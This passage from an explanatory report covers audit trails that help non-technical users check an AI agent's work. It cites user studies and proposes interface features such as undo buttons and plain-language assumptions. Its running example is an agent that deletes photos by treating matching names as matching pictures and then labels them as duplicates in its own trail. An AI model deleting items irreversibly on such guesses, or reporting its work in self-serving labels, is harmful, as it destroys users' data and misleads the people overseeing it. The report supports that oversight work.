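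Participants explained the agent's work in more detail after using Pista and found slightly more problems per session (2.12 versus 1.75). They completed about as much of the task correctly with either agent (53% with Pista, 50% with the other). They trusted Pista more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. Taking part in the agent's work seems to have improved people's understanding more than their results, and it may affect confidence the same way a readable trace does.

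The study didn't measure how useful it is to be able to stop the next step, which matters much more for a deletion than for a spreadsheet formula that the user can change back.

### A trail for someone without technical training

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build audit interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did for them. The studies above suggest what such an interface should contain, but none of them specifically recruited people without a technical background.

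| Feature | How it would help the photo owner | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions in everyday words | He would see that the agent treated matching names as matching pictures | Tests with technology employees; no fewer wrong answers accepted in the third study |
| What the agent guessed or couldn't find | He would know which part to check | Praised by some of the same employees, but never tested separately |
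| The affected items themselves | He could look at the deleted pictures instead of a list of file names | No user test in these studies |
| Questions in ordinary language | He could ask which deleted pictures had no exact copy | Four expert reviewers |
| Who decided what, and what they saw | He could tell his own choices from the agent's | Chopin's log, with no user test |
| An undo button for each action | He could restore a picture without knowing where the backup is | A design proposal |

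The undo button comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also advises telling users plainly when they can't undo an action and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up to a mistaken email. For the photographs, the button would work only if the program had copied them before deleting them. The copies would take up the space the owner wanted to free, so the program would also need to tell him when it will discard the copies.

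The list of affected pictures should come from a separate record of the file operations, as in the Cumulative Consent Ledger, because the agent would also label the pictures as duplicates in the trail. The owner would still have to look through 214 pictures, so the list should show pairs with different contents first.

Researchers could test these features by giving non-technical users the records of several finished tasks, some with a harmful mistake and some without. They would need to measure how many mistakes the users found, how often the users objected to sound work, and how confident they were in their wrong judgments.
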